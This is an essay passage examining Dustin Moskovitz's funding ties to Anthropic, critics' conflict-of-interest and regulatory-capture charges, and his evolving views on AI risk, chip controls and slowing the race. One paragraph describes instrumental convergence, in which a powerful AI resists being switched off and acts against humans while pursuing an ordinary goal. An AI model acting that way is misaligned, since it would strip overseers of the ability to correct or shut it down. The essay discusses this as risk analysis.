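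Critics say the couple's stake in Anthropic compromises the groups that judge the company, because many of them depend on the couple's money. Their usual example is METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. An evaluator that found a serious problem might delay a release and lower the share price. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the stock will react if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits. Even if nobody pressured them, an evaluator's staff might soften a finding because they worried about the next grant.

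The charge holds in full only if METR depends on the couple and their foundation owns the shares. The evidence that METR depends on them is thin. Longterm Wiki credits METR with more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy, but nearly all of that is a reported $10 million for a project METR shared with the research institute RAND. The only other grant it mentions is $265,000 in 2022. METR isn't among the 50 recent Good Ventures grants that Kindora lists, but the smallest of those is about $1.5 million, so the list could be missing smaller grants, as well as money from other channels.

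The charge applies better to other groups. Kindora's list includes $2.3 million for Pattern Labs, a security company that has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous hacking abilities. It also includes two grants to RAND and one to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both organizations study how governments should treat companies like Anthropic. These groups receive money from Good Ventures, but that alone doesn't show that they depend on it or that the foundation owns Anthropic shares.

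Levine convincingly answers the accusation that the couple stand to profit, as long as they can't take the shares back, but he doesn't address what the nonprofit gains. Moskovitz's conduct is a better defence. On the day of the IPO he publicly criticised Anthropic for moving too fast, which someone protecting the share price would not do. This is good evidence that he speaks freely, but weaker evidence that grantees do, since they have more to lose by offending a funder.

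Anthropic has responded more about its commercial incentives than about its critics' funding. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". Dario Amodei said on the day of the IPO that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

Anthropic also faces plenty of open criticism from people who work on AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO. This criticism shows that the couple's stake hasn't silenced the whole field, but it can't rule out self-censorship, because people who keep quiet don't appear among the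 public critics.

The conflict would remain even if the couple's old stake disappeared. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported, and his wife is its president. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. When the company was worth less, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this wealth has reached nonprofits yet.

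People in the effective altruism community have proposed safeguards for nonprofits funded by donors with large interests in AI companies. The nonprofits could publish how much of their money comes from these donors, and cap that share. The most sensitive, such as those that advise on AI policy, could refuse large gifts from them. Critical groups could get longer grants, with some protection if a funder declines to renew. Applying any of these rules to the couple's former stake would require knowing which nonprofit holds it.

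## What Moskovitz says about AI risk, the labs and regulation

Moskovitz has thought since at least 2023 that AI could make life far better and could also kill everyone. In 2023 he felt fortunate about the people running the big labs, but by November 2026 he wanted all the labs to slow down, including Anthropic, which he had helped get started.

### The open letters of 2023

Two open letters about AI circulated in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which had received one of Open Philanthropy's first AI grants, published the first in March. Its signers wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but Moskovitz did not. In October 2025 he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that the effective altruists who want a pause are "just a particular subgroup"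 and added, "I'm not on that letter" (Stratechery, *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*).

He did sign the second, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which came out in May. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An archived copy of the list of signatories includes him as co-founder and chief executive of Asana.

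His signature is good evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but it doesn't show that he wanted anyone to slow down. The statement proposes no law or limit on training. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it, and their companies went on building bigger models.

### Selling AI and worrying about it

By then Asana was adding AI to its product. It had set up a team that worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its software could draft tasks and summarise long threads. So Moskovitz ran a company that depended on the frontier labs while funding research into how their products might go wrong.

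Moskovitz made the hopeful case for AI in a June 2023 essay, *AI can make work more human*. He imagined software that holds back unimportant messages, finds meeting times that don't break up everyone's day, and notices good work instead of spying on staff. He wrote that his worries "go well beyond the potential impact to work" but did not say what they were, and he believed people would overcome them.

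He was more specific that August in *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*, an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. He said he woke up every day amazed at what AI could do, "and also I hope it doesn't kill us". He compared AI safety to driving. People who get into a car expect to arrive, but they wear a seatbelt, and the state licenses drivers and sets the rules of the road. The comparison is an argument for regulating AI, and in 2023 he didn't argue for cutting back on it.

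One of the two main dangers Moskovitz described was that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen. He said language models gave such a person little help in 2023, but within one to three model generations they might get an attacker past the steps where people usually fail. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly by guarding uranium, but biology has no equivalent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut customers off, but once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can remove its safeguards.

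His other worry was alignment. Whatever a system's goal is, having more resources and staying switched on will usually help it achieve that goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Humans are the most likely to switch it off, so a powerful enough system might act against them while pursuing some ordinary goal. He pointed out that none of this requires the system to be conscious.

Moskovitz thought both problems could be solved, but he worried about the time available. He admires the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow, and who wants no constraints on AI. Moskovitz said he basically agreed with Deutsch about solving problems. But societies usually have decades to solve very hard problems, and extremely powerful AI might arrive in ten years, or even in the next year. He also thought the dangers were less likely than Eliezer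 Yudkowsky does, one of the best-known writers who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction.

Moskovitz told Ferriss, "I think we're really fortunate in who runs the current big labs." He knew Altman very well and was close to the Anthropic team, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. He thought the main thing in everyone's favour was that these people feared for their own lives and families. But at least ten other groups were also building AI, and because safety work takes money and time, a careful lab risked falling behind. He proposed persuading more of the other groups to care about safety and getting the labs to talk to one another.

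That remedy doesn't fit his diagnosis very well, because if whoever is careful loses ground to competitors, leaders who care will be under the same pressure as the others. Moskovitz partly acknowledged this when he said he didn't know how long the good situation would last. Three months later, D'Angelo was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman.

### Why he left Asana

Moskovitz had stepped down as Asana's chief executive by the time he talked to Thompson on 10 October 2025. One reason he gave was that the job had worn him out. He is an introvert who never meant to manage people, and for 13 years he had to "put on this face day after day".

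The other reason was AI. "I'm pretty much a short timelines person," he said, meaning that he thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away. The couple's giving had become larger and more urgent, and he couldn't do both jobs properly. When he disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers, he had no time to pursue his side of the argument. Near the end of the interview he called this "probably the prime driver". He had also begun building prototypes with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to understand the technology first-hand.

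Moskovitz invested in an AI company called Vicarious in 2012, and when effective altruists first told him about the risks of AI, he thought they were science fiction. He assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet and turn it off if there was a problem. He now calls that idea "so dumb", because connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did. Somebody even built a program called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying the world.

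He was also wrong about what the models would be able to do. When OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, he thought such systems would never scale because they couldn't do maths. He later reviewed his predictions and found they had been wrong. Thompson should probably have pressed him on this, because someone who was badly wrong in one direction can overcorrect, and short timelines are also a forecast. Moskovitz did hedge somewhat, saying "I don't know what's going to happen". He thinks short timelines are likely enough to act on, which is a weaker claim than saying they are right.

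### The argument with Ben Thompson

Thompson asked whether there was a tension between promoting AI at Asana and funding AI safety. Moskovitz said there was only on the surface. He expected something "pretty bad" to happen with AI and thought the backlash would hurt both Asana and the labs, so even a company that wanted to go fast should go more slowly. This is a business argument for caution, and it doesn't depend on AI causing human extinction. But a rival could accept the argument and still race, hoping that another company causes the accident.

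He found his ties to the labs harder to defend. Work that makes a model more capable may also make it more dangerous, and he thought even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, carried this risk. He said that he and his colleagues discuss it a lot and that he did not feel "super resolved" about it.

Thompson accepts that AI carries risks but is sceptical of most proposed solutions. He doubts that any regulator would be wise enough to write good rules. He thinks it more plausible that the world will have many competing AI systems that keep each other in check. Moskovitz also expects many powerful systems rather than one winner, "if we survive". He doesn't think any lab has much of a technical lead that others can't copy, though Anthropic might if it kept its next coding model for itself. But he is much less sure than Thompson that competition makes the industry safe.

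Their clearest disagreement was over American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Thompson argued that the Biden administration had used an option it could use only once, because it believed AI would advance very quickly. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the controls slow China during the period that matters most, but if it takes twenty or thirty years, China has time to build its own chip industry and the United States has damaged the relationship for little gain. Moskovitz said that Open Philanthropy was "certainly" involved in the chip policy and that this could be a legitimate disagreement. He supports acting now because he thinks powerful AI could arrive soon. Thompson expects slower progress but conceded that a much earlier take-off would change the debate.

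Neither man could settle this in an interview, since it depends on a forecast. Someone with short timelines can also do real harm here by being wrong, and the harm would show up only years later.

### "Slow down and stop racing"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown himself. Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* that both rivals supported him. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to slow development.

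Moskovitz remained worried, and wrote several social media posts that year about AI advancing too quickly for society to control. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's IPO, he gave the New York Times a statement, which Jacobine reproduces. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," it begins. "A.I. is moving too fast," he went on. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

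This goes well beyond his earlier statements. The year before, he had recommended moving "a little slower in order to move fast", and his harshest comment about the labs was that competition drove them. Now he named the company he had backed, and he dropped the promise that caution would pay off commercially. He still did not ask for a pause, or say whether Anthropic should slow down if nobody else does. That is the hard case, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

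Moskovitz may have had less influence inside Anthropic by then. He told Thompson in 2025 that he was a board observer there, but the Times described the role in the past tense. If he had left the role, he had few ways to influence the company other than speaking in public.

Anthropic assumes that other companies will build powerful AI whatever it does. It therefore argues for staying at the frontier, because a careful company among the leaders can study the strongest models and governments will listen to it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. Competitors would then have to match its safety work to keep their customers.

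The events of September give this argument some support, since Altman and Musk would hardly have endorsed a call for restraint from a company without a leading model. But endorsing the call did not require them to act on it, and two months later Anthropic was selling shares to investors who expect growth.

Moskovitz's own observations count against the idea of a race to the top. In the Stratechery interview he said that the AI systems with the most impressive demos tend to have the fewest controls, because leaving out permissions is the easiest way to make a good demo. If buyers reward that, competition makes the systems less safe. He used the name "Moloch" for such pressures, which lead everyone to a result nobody wanted. He also said that the researchers who worried about GPT-2 in 2019 feared that its release would be "the starting gun" for a race, not that it would take over the world.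 By that reasoning, a company that keeps releasing better models adds to the race even if each model is safe.

Other former allies have gone further than Moskovitz. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety, joined the protest outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Moskovitz asked only for a change of speed. Anthropic's leaders say they want that too, but he disagrees with them about whether the company is doing it.

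### Regulation and political money

Moskovitz usually talks about regulation in general terms rather than about particular bills. He told Ferriss that AI needs something like the rules for drivers, and told Thompson that most of what Open Philanthropy had tried on policy had "just gotten nowhere". He said his reaction to complaints about a patchwork of state AI laws is "Can we have one first?" That was a little unfair, since California had enacted a law on frontier AI eleven days earlier, though Congress had passed nothing comparable.

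The couple fund policy work mainly through research groups such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. American tax law heavily penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, so Good Ventures mostly funds research, training and advice.

The couple gave $44 million to support Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Joe Biden in 2020, before frontier AI was a significant issue in Congress. The donations are therefore poor evidence of an attempt to buy influence over AI law, but they could still make the Democrats who now write it more willing to listen to Moskovitz.

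They could also make it harder to work with Republicans, whose votes any lasting federal law would probably need. The couple's best-known political gifts all went to one party, so Good Ventures' decision to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work looks sensible.

### The charge of buying influence over AI law

Critics were accusing Moskovitz of buying AI law well before Anthropic's shares were worth billions. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The newsletter From the New World warned that an "extreme ideology", paid for by Moskovitz and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, was close to capturing the state. It described both men as believing that AI research will probably cause human extinction. Moskovitz has never put it that strongly, and he told Ferriss that he was optimistic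 about people's ability to deal with the risks.

Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, an investor's letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, makes a better argument. It accuses the bill's sponsors of having "cherry-picked views from the people they've funded". It also objects that key writings on AI risk appear on blogs instead of at the main machine-learning conferences, and that the same funders pay many of the readers. The point applies to Moskovitz and Tuna even if the letter doesn't name them. When one funder provides more than half of a field's money, ten groups that agree may not have formed their views independently, and a legislator can't easily tell whether they did.

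The bill failed despite the money, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom and Wiener are both Democrats, so gifts to the party could not have bought a unified position on the bill. The chip controls are better evidence of influence, because Moskovitz says Open Philanthropy was involved in them.

Since Anthropic's value rose, critics have also alleged a financial motive. Bass (2026), a commentator on X who wants Congress to investigate, claims that Anthropic and its donors have built a system for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. He says Anthropic's success makes Good Ventures richer, and Good Ventures then funds groups that test AI models, such as METR, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. In his account, the journalism frightens the public into demanding regulation, which METR supplies. He values Good Ventures'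 Anthropic shares at $7.7 billion and says they make up most of its assets.

Much of this is guesswork. Bass treats Good Ventures as the owner of the shares, which nobody has confirmed, and his $7.7 billion may only be the old $500 million estimate scaled up with Anthropic's valuation. A bigger problem is that Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't be the reason the couple took up the cause. The shares could still affect which groups get money now.

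Bass's argument also depends on regulation being good for Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested one way it might be. He read Amodei's call for a slowdown as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). This reading has some merit, because Moskovitz has said since 2023 that openly released models are harder to make safe than hosted ones, and rules based on that view would most burden competitors that give their models away. Anthropic could profit from the view even if Moskovitz holds it sincerely.

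But safety advocates don't behave much like Anthropic's lobby. The company's draft of a federal AI law leaked in the autumn of 2026. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk very seriously, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Bass counts Coxon as part of the machine, but a ban on recursive self-improvement would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone.

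Moskovitz responded to such charges before most of them were made. When Thompson said that giving effective altruists millions meant enabling all of them, Moskovitz replied that there is no single organisation to enable. "We give particular orgs money to do particular things that we think are justified," he said, and those groups fight among themselves about pauses, timelines and much else. That is a fair reply to the claim that he directs a movement, but it doesn't address the letter to Wiener, because people who disagree about a pause can still share an interest in keeping the same donor happy.
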